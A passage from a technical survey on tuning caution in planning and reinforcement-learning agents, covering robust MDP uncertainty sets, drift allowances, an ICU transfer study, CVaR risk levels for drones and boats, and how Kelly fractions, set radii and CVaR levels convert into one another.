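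The other method, RSVF, drops the requirement that the set contain the true model. It starts from a guess at the states' values and builds the smallest set whose worst case is, with the required confidence, no better than the true model for those values. Solving the robust problem with that set produces new values. If the set is not safe for the new values, the method enlarges it to cover them as well and solves again. This loop may never end, in which case the developer can fall back on the plain Bayesian sets.

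Petrik and Russell first tested the sets on a single action that leads to one of five states, worth 1 to 5, with 200 simulated logs for each log length. The target confidence was 95% for all the methods. With the standard and plain Bayesian sets, the guaranteed return never exceeded the policy's actual return, so these sets were more cautious than the developer had asked for. With RSVF, the guaranteed return was too high in 5% of cases, exactly the permitted rate. Planning on the average model without an uncertainty set gave the closest estimates but no useful guarantee.

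Even RSVF was too cautious in complete decision processes. These included RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent must swim against a current to reach the larger reward, and a pest-control problem. In both, none of the robust methods guaranteed a higher return than its policy achieved. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, an earlier version of the work, also found RSVF too cautious in a pest-control model, although its bounds there were almost twice as tight as those of the plain Bayesian sets. They attribute the remaining caution to rectangularity, approximations in building the sets, and the need to cover all states at once.

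The shape of an ambiguity set can matter more than its radius. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) weights each next state in the distance that defines the set, with larger weights for states whose values are unusually high or low. This makes the set narrow in the directions where an error would greatly reduce the return. The table gives the return that each method could guarantee at 95% confidence from 100 samples of each state–action pair.

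| Problem | Standard L1 set | Bayesian L1 set | Weighted Bayesian L1 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 490 | 2,278 | 21,591 |
| Pest control | −110,656 | −107,348 | −7,552 |
| Inventory | 184 | 295 | 419 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3.5 | 23.9 | 26.4 |

The prior alone raised the guarantee almost fivefold in RiverSwim but by only 3% in pest control, where nearly all the gain came from the weights. These figures compare guaranteed returns, and a policy with a low guarantee may still perform well. The guarantee matters most before deployment. Petrik and Russell point out that the people in charge can respond to a low guarantee by collecting more data or keeping their existing policy.

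The Bayesian guarantee depends on an accurate prior. In the single-action test, the researchers drew the true model from the same prior that the method used, so the prior was correct by construction. A developer with many deployments could build a prior from the other offices, which would apply shrinkage to the transition probabilities. But the guarantee could then be false for an unusual office.

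### The radius that performs best

A designer can choose a radius to obtain a guarantee or to get good results on new data, and these goals can require very different values.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, Chen, Yu and Haskell (2018) measured how results change with the radius. They used the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Under this distance, mistaking a demand of two units for three is a smaller error than mistaking it for four, whereas the L1 distance treats both errors alike.

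Their test was an inventory problem in which a seller orders stock over five periods without knowing the demand, which ranges from zero to four units and averages two. Each unit costs 1 to order, 2 to hold and 3 to owe to a customer. The researchers computed an ordering rule from either 5 or 15 samples at each of many radii, measured its average cost on 10,000 new samples, and repeated the experiment 2,000 times.

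The mean cost rose as the radius grew, while the standard deviation went up and down without a clear pattern. Earlier work with a different distance had found that costs became more predictable as the mean rose, which would make the higher mean acceptable. With 15 samples, radii of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 appeared to be worse than 0.2 on both measures. Adding data helped more reliably than increasing the radius. At most radii, going from 5 to 15 samples lowered the mean cost slightly and the standard deviation a lot. Chen and colleagues left open how to choose the radius and suggested cross-validation, which means fitting on one part of the data and testing on the rest.

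Later experiments in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) showed a different relationship between radius and performance. They tested several robust controllers on a system with random disturbances, averaging over 200 trials. As the radius grew from zero, all the robust controllers at first outperformed one that treated the sample as exact, but at large radii several became too cautious and their performance fell. The best radius depends on the true distribution, so nobody can compute it in advance, but cross-validation can approximate it.

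*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) warns that cross-validation, too, can be very imprecise, and so misleading, when data are scarce or biased. Its example is a knapsack problem, in which a planner looks for the cheapest items that together reach a required total. The uncertainty sets that did well on new data contained none of the training points, so their good performance cannot have come from covering the truth, which is what the standard guarantee relies on. The only notable benefit of a larger set was less variable results.

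A developer who needs a guarantee should therefore choose the radius differently from one who wants the best average result. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) gives conditions on the radius, and in some cases explicit formulas for it, that ensure the computed value bounds the real one with high probability for a finite sample. No single radius seems to give good average results everywhere, since the best value was close to zero in one of the inventory and control experiments and clearly above zero in the other.

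### Estimation error and drift

So far the radius has covered only estimation error. Developers often want it to cover drift as well, because the firm may hire staff or change suppliers after the agent has learned its probabilities. Estimation error and drift need separate numbers.

Suppose that today's probabilities lie within an L1 distance d of those that produced the log. A set of radius ψ(n) covers the old probabilities, so a set of radius

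ψ(n) + d

covers today's with the same confidence. The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the second does not shrink at all. With d = 0.05, the expense agent's radius is 0.58 at 100 records, 0.10 at 10,000 and still 0.055 at a million.

With a modest drift allowance of d = 0.05, the agent needs about 27,000 records, instead of 4,100, before it may cancel anything without asking a person. With d = 0.1, it must ask every time, however long and clean its record, because the allowance alone exceeds the break-even radius of 0.082.

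A developer can't get d from the log alone. Cross-validation uses only data from before the change, so even a perfect score gives no information about the change. The developer can compare the log's early years with its later ones, or measure other offices before and after similar changes. Both comparisons show how large past changes were, but somebody still has to judge whether the next one will be similar.

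Rectangular sets partly make up for their caution by protecting against probabilities that keep changing, as long as the probabilities stay inside the set. Chen and colleagues considered one case in which nature chooses the probabilities once and another in which it may choose again at every step. Over an unlimited horizon, the same policy is optimal in both cases. But if the set's radius covers only estimation error, the set becomes very small as the log grows, and a small change is then enough to move the probabilities outside it.

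Derman and colleagues note that Petrik and Russell's method assumes a single fixed model behind the data and that nobody had tested it on changing dynamics. Their own method keeps the radius fixed and moves the centre of the set as new observations arrive. It also encourages the agent to explore where its estimates are uncertain, which helps the agent notice changes. In their experiments, the agent adapted significantly faster to new dynamics than robust agents with fixed sets. The agent still needs to experience some of the new conditions before it can adapt, so an allowance for drift remains useful until it catches up.

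### Moving patients to intensive care

Most tests of robust planning use invented problems, but *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) uses hospital records. Patients on an ordinary ward sometimes deteriorate suddenly and need an emergency transfer to the intensive care unit (ICU). Moving them earlier improves their chances but fills beds that others may need. The caution parameter is the severity score at which the hospital moves a patient before an emergency.

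The data covered 296,381 stays at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California, and the researchers used 174,632 of them. Every six hours, an early-warning system estimated each patient's risk of deterioration, and the researchers sorted these estimates into ten severity levels. In their decision process, a patient on the ward moves to another level, recovers, dies or has an emergency, unless the hospital transfers the patient first. The researchers estimated the 130 transition probabilities from the records. Because they had so much data, the margins of error were only about 0.0001 to 0.001.

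The researchers built three uncertainty sets from those margins. One was rectangular. For the other two, they modeled the ten levels as mixtures of eight shared factors, so an error in one level's probabilities came with related errors in similar levels. This is more realistic because traits such as age or previous illness affect a patient's course at every level. These two sets also remain tractable, unlike most non-rectangular sets.

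They then simulated a whole hospital. Under the worst case in the smallest set, which allowed deviations of only about 0.0001, mortality rose by 18% to 23%, depending on the transfer threshold. Under the worst cases in the other two sets, it rose by 40% to 50%. Errors this small can matter because a patient's risk of dying in any one six-hour period is also small, and the same errors apply in every period.

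The usual check in medicine, which draws probabilities at random from within their margins of error, would have missed this. When the researchers drew 20 such sets, mortality moved by 3.8% on average and by 8.8% at most. Random errors in 130 numbers mostly cancel out, whereas in the worst case they all do harm together. The random draws are probably a better forecast of the effect of estimation error. The worst case looks more like drift, because a new disease or a staff shortage could push many of the probabilities in the same direction.

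Robust planning lowered the threshold for moving patients only slightly, from level 6 with the estimated probabilities to level 5 with any of the three uncertainty sets. Grand-Clément and colleagues also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, allowing for error never makes the hospital wait longer to move a patient.

That result depends on what the hospital wants to protect. Suppose it must keep average ICU occupancy below 72% and wants the lowest mortality within that limit. Using the estimated probabilities, it would choose level 5, which moves 27.1% of patients early, but occupancy would reach 74.0% in the worst case. A manager who allows for the worst case in the smallest set would choose level 6, which moves 10.2% of patients early and keeps occupancy at 71.9%. The radius determines how much error to allow for. Allowing for that error lowers the threshold when the reward is meant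 to protect patients from deterioration and raises it when the reward is meant to protect beds.

The rewards were also the least certain part of the model. The researchers chose them by judgment, and they report that the best thresholds depend heavily on that choice, while the rise in worst-case mortality does not. In the worst cases of the two factor-based sets, some probabilities fell slightly outside the original margins of error. In one example from the smallest set, 5 of the 130 numbers were outside, and in an example from the other factor-based set, 20 were.

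The model used one set of transition probabilities for all 21 hospitals, so its threshold is a global default. Pooling their data made the margins of error small. An average hospital has about 8,300 stays, which alone would give margins more than four times as wide. But the pooled margins describe only the uncertainty about the average hospital. If the hospitals differ from one another by more than a few parts in ten thousand, which seems likely, a particular hospital's true probabilities could lie well outside the smallest set. To size a set for one hospital, the researchers would have to estimate how much the hospitals differ, which is the quantity B from the basic trade-off.

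## Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning in drones and boats

A robust planner guards against errors in its model, but even an agent with a perfect model can get a bad outcome by chance. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning lets a developer give bad outcomes more weight than an average would by setting one number, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) level. Researchers have tested it mostly on small drones and simulated boats, where the bad outcome is usually a collision.

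### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards until the end of a run. Standard methods such as the deep Q-network (DQN) learn only the average return of each action. Distributional reinforcement learning also learns how the returns vary. Its version of the Bellman equation is

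Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Z(s′, a′),

where Z is the random return, R is the immediate reward and a′ is the next action. The equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. An action that always earns 10 and one that earns either 120 or −100 with equal chance look identical to a DQN, because their averages are the same, but their distributions are very different.

Most of the drone and boat studies use an implicit quantile network (IQN). It takes an observation and a number τ between 0 and 1, and for each action it predicts the return that the agent will fall short of with probability τ. For τ = 0.1, training penalises a prediction that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The average penalty is therefore lowest when 10% of returns lie below the prediction.

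Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average of the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR(s, a) = (1/α) ∫ Z_u(s, a) du, with u running from 0 to α,

where Z_u is the network's output for τ = u. (The same number is also a worst case over altered probabilities, which connects it to robust planning.) To use level α, the agent draws a few dozen values of τ between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1, averages the network's outputs for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. The network itself stays the same, so a developer can change the level between flights, or at every step of one flight, without retraining.

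Suppose a drone can fly through a gap between two trees or take a detour. The gap has a 0.9 probability of earning 48 and a 0.1 probability of a collision, which earns −25. The detour always earns 35. At level 1, the gap scores 40.7, so the drone flies through it. The gap scores 33.4 at level 0.5 and 18.8 at level 0.25, so the drone takes the detour at both levels. The drone switches from the gap to the detour when the level falls below about 0.56.

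A lower CVaR level guards only against bad outcomes the network has learned to predict. If the drone never encountered gusts of wind in training, its predicted distribution for the gap doesn't reflect them, and no CVaR level will make the drone allow for them.

### Three rules for choosing the level

A *fixed* level stays the same throughout deployment. The developer may use one default for all environments or set a level for each.

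The *distance* rule comes from *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McConnell and Englot, 2023), which simulated a boat among obstacles and unknown currents. The level is the distance to the nearest obstacle divided by 10 metres, the range of the boat's sensor. At 4 metres, for example, it is 0.4. If no obstacle is in range, the level is 1.

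Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, instead used the spread of the network's own predictions. Their method, ART-IQN, takes the lower half of the predicted returns and computes their average squared distance from the median. A large value means that the bad outcomes are much worse than the typical one. With the step size that Liu and colleagues used, the level is

α = 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(−w)),

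where w falls at each step by as much as the spread has risen since the step before, and rises when the spread shrinks. The method's name for this update is forecasting, but the step-by-step changes simply add up, so the level depends only on the present spread and a constant fixed at the start. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DRL-ORA*, suggest that this lack of memory may explain why ART-IQN does less well among many obstacles.

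The spread is also measured in squared units of reward. The rewards for reaching the goal and for colliding are twice as large in the boat simulation as in the drone simulation. That alone would make the spread four times as large and w four times as sensitive, so a step size that suits the drone may be wrong for the boat. Liu and colleagues set the step size by hand and list this as a weakness.

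Both rules adjust caution online, but they respond to sensor readings or predictions, and a collision that has already happened does not change them. Neither rule sets a minimum for caution. The 0.1 in ART-IQN's formula limits how cautious the drone can become, but the level can return almost to 1, the least cautious setting, whenever the predictions look safe.

In their own simulations, Liu and colleagues trained the network on a new random level in each run and then tested it on 100 layouts with 12 obstacles. Collisions fell from 41% of flights at level 1 to 17% at level 0.1. But average flight time rose from 8 to 19 seconds, and because more flights ran out of time, the success rate hardly changed (57% and 59%). With ART-IQN's adaptive rule, 70% of flights succeeded and 15% ended in a collision, compared with 67% and 25% at the best fixed level, 0.25. With only 100 layouts, the difference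 in success could easily be chance. The difference in collisions is somewhat better evidence for the adaptive rule.

### A boat that failed more often when it was more cautious

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, compared all three rules on both vehicles. Their simulated boat had a forward-looking sonar with a range of about 10 metres and could not detect the whirlpools that pushed it off course. The easy setting had 4 whirlpools and 6 obstacles, the medium one 6 and 8, and the hard one 8 and 10. For each setting, the researchers generated three sets of 50 layouts.

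They tested a standard IQN and their own variant, PAIQN, which differs in its training. At each decision during training, PAIQN gives the predicted quantiles random weights, so the agent tries out many attitudes to risk. The weights become more equal as training goes on. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

| Rule during deployment | IQN, easy | IQN, hard | PAIQN, easy | PAIQN, medium | PAIQN, hard |
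|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level 0.25 | 30.7 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| Fixed level 0.50 | 54.7 | 43.3 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 82.7 |
| Fixed level 0.75 | 92.0 | 67.3 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 81.3 |
| Fixed level 1 | 92.7 | 73.3 | 96.0 | 86.7 | 82.7 |
| Distance | 92.7 | 74.0 | 96.7 | 89.3 | 80.0 |
| Lower-tail spread | 89.3 | 65.3 | 96.0 | 85.3 | 72.0 |
| PAIQN's robust rule | – | – | 97.3 | 90.0 | 86.7 |

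The standard IQN did worst at the most risk-averse level, 0.25, and best among the fixed levels at level 1, which has no risk aversion. In the medium setting, its average reward rose from −84 at level 0.25 to 59 at level 1. Zhang and colleagues recorded nearly all failures in the easy setting as collisions and the few others as time-outs. Collisions therefore ended about 68% of runs at level 0.25 and 7% at level 1.

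### Why more risk aversion produced more collisions

The scoring partly explains this, because Zhang and colleagues counted a boat that left the test area as a collision. Lin and colleagues, who designed the original task, reported these exits separately. In their version of the hard setting, the boat left the area in 29% of runs at level 0.25 and in 3% at level 1. The other failures, which were collisions and time-outs, made up 11% of runs at level 0.25 and 21% at level 1. So the cautious boat probably hit fewer obstacles. Lin and colleagues say it left the area because it moved so far away to avoid risk.

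The training explains why the boat would do that. In Lin and colleagues' simulator, a training run ended when the boat hit an obstacle, reached the goal or had taken 1,000 steps. The reward included a penalty for collisions and a small penalty for each step, but none for leaving the area. The network therefore learned to treat open water as safe, and a lower CVaR level made it favour open water more. Travel times in the newer study fit this explanation. Even the successful runs in the easy setting took 83 seconds on average at level 0.25, compared with 35 at level 1.

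A low level can also make an agent worse at avoiding obstacles. Suppose a collision is worth −50 and reaching the goal is worth 100. One course has a 30% chance of a collision, another has a 60% chance, and both otherwise reach the goal. Their average returns are 55 and 10, but at level 0.25 both score −50, because the worst quarter of outcomes on each course consists entirely of collisions. The agent then has no reason to prefer the safer course, and small errors in the network's predictions will determine its choice. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the failure of level 0.25 to its ignoring the upper three quarters of the predicted distribution. This problem should be most serious where collisions are likely, which is also where a developer would be most tempted to lower the level.

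Both teams trained the boat's standard IQN at level 1, so its predictions describe what happens if the boat keeps acting without risk aversion. When the boat is deployed at level 0.25, it also acts differently at every later step, so the predictions no longer describe the trip it will make.

Training at the intended level would not fully solve this. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, by Lim and Malik, shows that an agent that picks the action with the best CVaR at each step may learn a policy that is optimal under neither of the two usual definitions of CVaR for a sequence of decisions. One of these, static CVaR, is based on the worst share of whole trips, as judged from the start. If the worst quarter of trips all began badly, a boat that has begun well no longer needs to guard against those outcomes, but a rule that applies 0.25 afresh at every step keeps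 it just as cautious as before.

Lim and Malik's remedy is an extra variable that tracks the trip so far. The optimal policy is stable under their new rule, although *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) notes that the rule's behaviour is generally unknown for policies that are not yet optimal. Even with this tracking, one policy cannot always be the best for every risk level. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a small decision process in which a policy that is best for starting risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would have to take three different actions in the same state with the same remaining risk level. A developer can change the level without retraining, but the resulting policy may not be the best for the new level.

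Some robots use CVaR as a constraint on movement, and a strict level can cause problems there too. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot moving through a crowd. The robot computes a safety score for each nearby obstacle from its distance and how fast that distance is changing, and the CVaR of that score must not be negative. If the score is normally distributed, its mean must be at least 0.80 standard deviations above zero at level 0.5, 1.27 at level 0.25 and 2.06 at level 0.05. In a dense crowd, a stricter level may leave no movement that meets the requirement for every obstacle at once. Wang and colleagues instead trained the robot to choose its own level from moment to moment, and report that this gave the best overall performance in their simulations.

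### The best level depends on the agent as well as the environment

Zhang and colleagues also tested an indoor drone with four range sensors on three sets of 100 layouts, with up to 11 obstacles in each. The best fixed level for the standard IQN was 0.5, with 70.2% success and 6.2% collisions. That level would have been a poor choice for the boat, where level 1 was best in both the easy and the hard setting and level 0.5 lowered success by 38 percentage points in the easy one.

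The networks' training also differed, which weakens this argument for per-environment settings. Following the earlier studies, the researchers trained the boat's IQN at level 1 and the drone's on a new random level in each run. Training affects which level works best, because with PAIQN the same drone did best at a fixed level of 1 (84.0% success) instead of 0.5.

In the two boat studies, the same level also gave different results with different networks. At level 0.5, Lin and colleagues' IQN succeeded in 94% of easy runs and 76% of hard ones, compared with 54.7% and 43.3% for Zhang and colleagues' IQN. Both teams used the same numbers of whirlpools and obstacles and trained at level 1, so a developer could not have predicted from measurements of the water which result they would get. The level has to be tested with the network that will use it, and perhaps again after retraining.

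Neither of the older adaptive rules clearly beat a well-chosen fixed level. With the standard IQN in the hard boat setting, the distance rule succeeded in 74.0% of runs, level 1 in 73.3%, and the lower-tail rule in 65.3%. The difference between the first two is one run in 150. On the drone, the lower-tail rule (68.7%) and the distance rule (63.3%) both did worse than the fixed level of 0.5. The label "best fixed" suggests that the researchers picked that level from the test results, which may have given it an advantage, but the distance rule's 7-point deficit is hard to explain that way.

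Zhang and colleagues argue that the adaptive rules depend on signals that may miss the danger. Distance to an obstacle says little about a whirlpool that the sonar cannot see. Their robust rule does without such signals. It scores each action by its worst weighted average,

Q(s, a) = min over w of Σ w_k Z_k(s, a), subject to Σ w_k ln(K w_k) ≤ ρ,

where Z_k is the k-th of K = 64 predicted quantiles, the weights w_k are non-negative and add up to 1, and ρ is a radius around equal weights. As in a robust decision process, a larger radius makes the agent more cautious.

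For a small radius ρ, the score is approximately the mean return minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. The researchers chose ρ for each task on separate validation scenarios and then kept it fixed, at 0.005 for the boat and 0.0001 for the drone. The deduction is therefore a tenth of a standard deviation for the boat and about a seventieth for the drone. If returns were normally distributed, CVaR levels of about 0.95 and 0.995 would have the same effect. The most successful rule in the study was thus almost risk-neutral. A fixed CVaR level of 0.95 might have done as well, but the study tested no fixed levels between 0.75 and 1.

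The robust rule's advantage was also small. In the hard boat setting, it succeeded in 86.7% of runs, four points more than PAIQN at level 1, a difference of six runs out of 150. On the drone, the difference was 0.3 points. The new training made a bigger difference, raising success at level 1 in the hard boat setting from 73.3% to 82.7%.

Zhang and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce tuning, but they still set the radius separately for each environment, and their two values differ by a factor of 50. The results don't show how much performance would have dropped with one shared radius. Since both values are so close to risk-neutral, the drop might have been small.

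### Adapting the level during training

Wu and colleagues' method, DRL-ORA, adjusts an agent's caution according to how little the agent knows, while staying risk-neutral towards randomness in the returns. It trains an ensemble of networks, ten in the drone task, and uses their disagreement about an action to measure the agent's lack of knowledge about it. For each state and action, it then looks for the CVaR level, between 0.1 and 1, that would have kept the risk-adjusted estimates steadiest so far, and updates that level throughout training.

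The idea came partly from an experiment on balancing a pole on a cart. An IQN whose level rose from 0.1 to 0.9 during training and then fell back to 0.1 did better than an IQN at any of the fixed levels tried. Early in training, the low level made the agent cautious about what it did not yet know, and later a higher level let it collect more reward.

Wu and colleagues then used Liu and colleagues' drone simulator, with its default training settings, and ran each method 500 times at each of three obstacle densities. The table gives the percentages of successes and collisions; the remaining runs ended without either. TOP is an earlier method that switches between optimism and pessimism based on recent rewards.

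| Method | 2 obstacles: success / collision | 6 obstacles: success / collision | 12 obstacles: success / collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, level 0.5 | 88 / 5 | 70 / 15 | 48 / 32 |
| IQN, level 1 | 88 / 4 | 74 / 10 | 52 / 25 |
| ART-IQN | 84 / 9 | 73 / 15 | 54 / 25 |
| TOP | 90 / 1 | 78 / 5 | 60 / 26 |
| DRL-ORA | 92 / 6 | 81 / 13 | 64 / 28 |

DRL-ORA reached the goal more often than either fixed level at every density, and its lead over level 1 grew from 4 percentage points with two obstacles to 12 with twelve. With 500 runs, a 12-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gain came from having fewer flights that ended with neither a success nor a collision. With twelve obstacles, 23% of level-1 flights ended that way, compared with 8% of DRL-ORA flights.

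However, DRL-ORA collided slightly more often than the IQN at level 1 at all three densities. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction. TOP had far fewer collisions than DRL-ORA with two and six obstacles, though its success rate was 2 or 3 percentage points lower. An owner with an expensive drone might well prefer TOP. ART-IQN had no clear advantage over the IQN at level 1 at any density, and with two obstacles it collided more than twice as often.

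The results for the two fixed levels also contradict the earlier drone results. Here, level 0.5 produced more collisions than level 1 at every density. With twelve obstacles, the rates were 32% and 25%, whereas Liu and colleagues' tests found 28% and 41%. Both studies used the same simulator and default settings, which is one more reason to doubt that a given CVaR level has a predictable effect on safety.

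### Tests on physical vehicles

The boat results all come from simulation. Lin and colleagues hoped to move to real hardware. The same group later built a system to work with a boat's onboard sensors (Lin, Szenher and colleagues, 2024, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning based Integrated Decision Making and Control*), but evaluated it in another, much more realistic simulator. Zhang and colleagues list tests on physical robots as future work.

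Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning has had at least one physical test on land. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) describes a policy that takes the risk level as an input, so a single network learns to act at many levels. In simulation, collisions fell as the level became more risk-averse. For the physical test, the researchers ran a wheeled robot through an office, where a comparison policy at level 0.25 was over-cautious and slow.

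Liu and colleagues ran the most informative physical test themselves, flying a 27.5-gram Crazyflie drone through three cluttered spaces, each 10 metres square, with artificial trees, boards and cylinders that it had not encountered in training. Each method made nine flights in the first space and three in each of the others. At level 1, the drone collided in 5 of its 15 flights, including all three in the most complex space. It completed all 15 flights at level 0.1 and all 15 with ART-IQN. In each space, ART-IQN was on average 15% to 20% faster than level 0.1.

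On real hardware, risk aversion prevented collisions, and adapting the level saved time. But 15 flights without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. The comparison also left out the levels between 0.1 and 1, so the flights can't show whether a middle level would have been good enough in these rooms. In the simulations with twelve obstacles, level 0.5 was faster than ART-IQN but collided nearly twice as often.

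A laptop ran the policy, and a motion-capture system in the room tracked the drone's position. In *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, a review of drones under 50 grams, Zango and Lan (2026) consider such arrangements unworkable in real deployments. They also identify a persistent gap in transferring learned policies from simulation to reality.

Liu and colleagues also built a U-shaped obstacle to test the policies on something unfamiliar. The drone got stuck in the corner with every policy, including ART-IQN. The researchers think such shapes were rare in training, and expect that adding similar ones to the simulator would solve the problem.

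## The three methods applied to one decision

A Kelly fraction, the radius of an uncertainty set and a CVaR level are on different scales, so a developer cannot tell which of two agents is more cautious by comparing these settings directly. For a simple decision, the developer can convert each setting exactly into the others, because each makes the agent act as if bad outcomes were more likely than it estimates.

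### One risky act and one safe act

Suppose an agent can take a risky act, which gains 4 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1, or a safe act, which always gains 1. The risky act gains 2.6 on average, so an agent with no caution takes it.

At any CVaR level α of at least 0.1, the worst share α of outcomes contains all of the losses and some of the gains. The risky act therefore scores

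[−10 × 0.1 + 4(α − 0.1)]/α = 4 − 1.4/α.

This equals 1 at α = 0.467, and the agent switches to the safe act below that level.

A robust planner assumes a loss probability q higher than the estimated 0.1, and values the risky act at 4 − 14q. It switches to the safe act when q exceeds 0.214, which is 0.1 divided by 0.467. The uncertainty set includes that probability if its L1 radius is at least 0.229. At 95% confidence, the standard formula for the radius, applied to this one act and its two outcomes, gives 0.229 after 168 trials. With the same estimate from fewer trials, the radius is larger and the planner chooses the safe act.

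A Kelly bettor changes the size of the stake instead of switching acts. If the risky act is treated as a bet that can be scaled, a win earns 40 cents for each dollar staked. A full Kelly bettor stakes 65% of wealth if the loss probability is 0.1 and 25% if it is 0.214. The second stake is 0.38 times the first, so an agent that bets 0.38 Kelly with a loss probability of 0.1 stakes the same amount as a full Kelly bettor who expects to lose 21.4% of the time.

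| Loss probability assumed | CVaR level | L1 radius | Value of the risky act | Choice | Kelly stake | Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 | Risky | 65% | 1 |
| 0.193 | 0.519 | 0.186 | 1.3 | Risky | 32.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.214 | 0.467 | 0.229 | 1 | Either | 25% | 0.38 |
| 0.286 | 0.350 | 0.371 | 0 | Safe | 0% | 0 |

The stakes in the table are for a bettor whose unstaked money earns nothing. If the bettor could put that money into the safe act and earn a profit of 1 for every 10 set aside, the full Kelly stake would be 53% at a loss probability of 0.1 and zero at 0.214. All three methods would then have the same cutoff for the risky act.

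The conversions hold only for this bet. A CVaR level of 0.467 multiplies the loss probability by 2.14, whereas a radius of 0.229 adds 11.4 percentage points to it. If the estimated loss probability were 1%, the first agent would act as if it were 2.1% and the second as if it were 12.4%. Two agents that behave identically in one environment can therefore behave very differently in another where losses are rarer.

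### Risk aversion as a worst case

For outcomes x₁, x₂, … with estimated probabilities p₁, p₂, …, CVaR at level α equals

min over q of Σ qᵢxᵢ, where 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and Σ qᵢ = 1.

Nature can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. The most harmful choice is to give the worst outcome as much probability as this limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This uses exactly the worst share α of the original distribution, so the weighted average is the average over that share.

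Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, considers a single α too inflexible. A low α can leave the good outcomes with no probability, and a high α may not add enough probability to the bad ones. Averaging CVaR at several levels avoids this, and Osogami shows that the average also equals a worst case over a set, but one with a more adjustable shape.

Another measure, entropic risk, replaces the limit with a charge. For a risk-aversion parameter λ > 0, its two equivalent forms are

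−(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λX)] = min over q of [ Σ qᵢxᵢ + KL(q, p)/λ ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nature may choose any probabilities for the outcomes that can occur, but it pays more the further they are from the estimates. (Osogami's paper prints the weight on the divergence as the parameter itself, where it should be the reciprocal.) In the example, the agent switches at λ = 0.119. Nature then raises the loss probability to 0.37, which lowers the average to −1.18, and pays a charge of 2.18, so the score is 1.

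Unlike a CVaR level, λ depends on the units of the payoffs. If payoffs were in cents instead of dollars, λ would have to be 100 times smaller to produce the same choices. A developer therefore cannot copy λ from an office that handles small sums to one that handles large sums and expect the same behaviour.

Another version, entropic value at risk, sets a hard limit on the divergence. Grand-Clément gives its worst-case form, in which a level of λ allows a divergence of up to −ln λ. In the example, the choice switches at a level of 0.945, which looks almost risk-neutral but is as cautious here as CVaR at 0.467.

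### What a Kelly fraction implies about its owner

Economists describe a taste for safety with power utility, which values final wealth W at W^(1−R)/(1 − R). R is the relative risk aversion, and R = 1 stands for the logarithm, which is Kelly's own objective. Suppose that prices are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, and that the investor adjusts the stake continuously. The best stake then maximises

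fm − Rf²v/2,

where m is the edge and v the variance of returns. The peak is at f = m/(Rv), or 1/R times the full Kelly stake. A Kelly fraction k therefore matches a risk aversion of 1/k. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020) calls this result well known, and Hakobyan and Lototsky attribute the general form to the economist Robert Merton.

Half Kelly corresponds to R = 2, where the utility of wealth W is −1/W. An owner with that utility would be indifferent between keeping her budget and tossing a coin that either made her infinitely rich or cost her half of it. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) notes that, more generally, utility has an upper limit for any fraction below 1, so there are losses that no gain can make up for. Many owners who pick half Kelly out of habit are probably less risk-averse than R = 2 implies.

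The match is only approximate for large bets with two outcomes. In the worked example, a Kelly fraction of 0.38 should correspond to a risk aversion of 2.6. But an owner with that risk aversion would stake 31% of her wealth, and her risk aversion would have to be 3.3 to bring the stake down to 25%.

A small fraction may also reflect a poor estimate of the edge. By Li's formula, a fraction of 0.38 is right for an owner with no special dislike of swings if the typical error in the estimated edge is 1.26 times the typical true edge. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) treats high risk aversion as a possible explanation of fractional Kelly, but favors one that keeps logarithmic utility. An observer who sees only the stake cannot tell whether the owner chose it out of dislike of swings or because the estimate was poor.

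### Ten decisions in a row

When an agent decides repeatedly, "CVaR at level 0.467" has two meanings. Suppose the agent must choose between ten independent risky acts and ten safe ones.

The agent can apply CVaR afresh at each step. Osogami proved that this is equivalent to robust planning with a rectangular set, in which each outcome's probability can be up to 1/α times its estimate at every step. The ten risky acts then score 10, the same as the ten safe ones. In this worst case, ten losses in a row are about 2,000 times as likely as the estimates imply.

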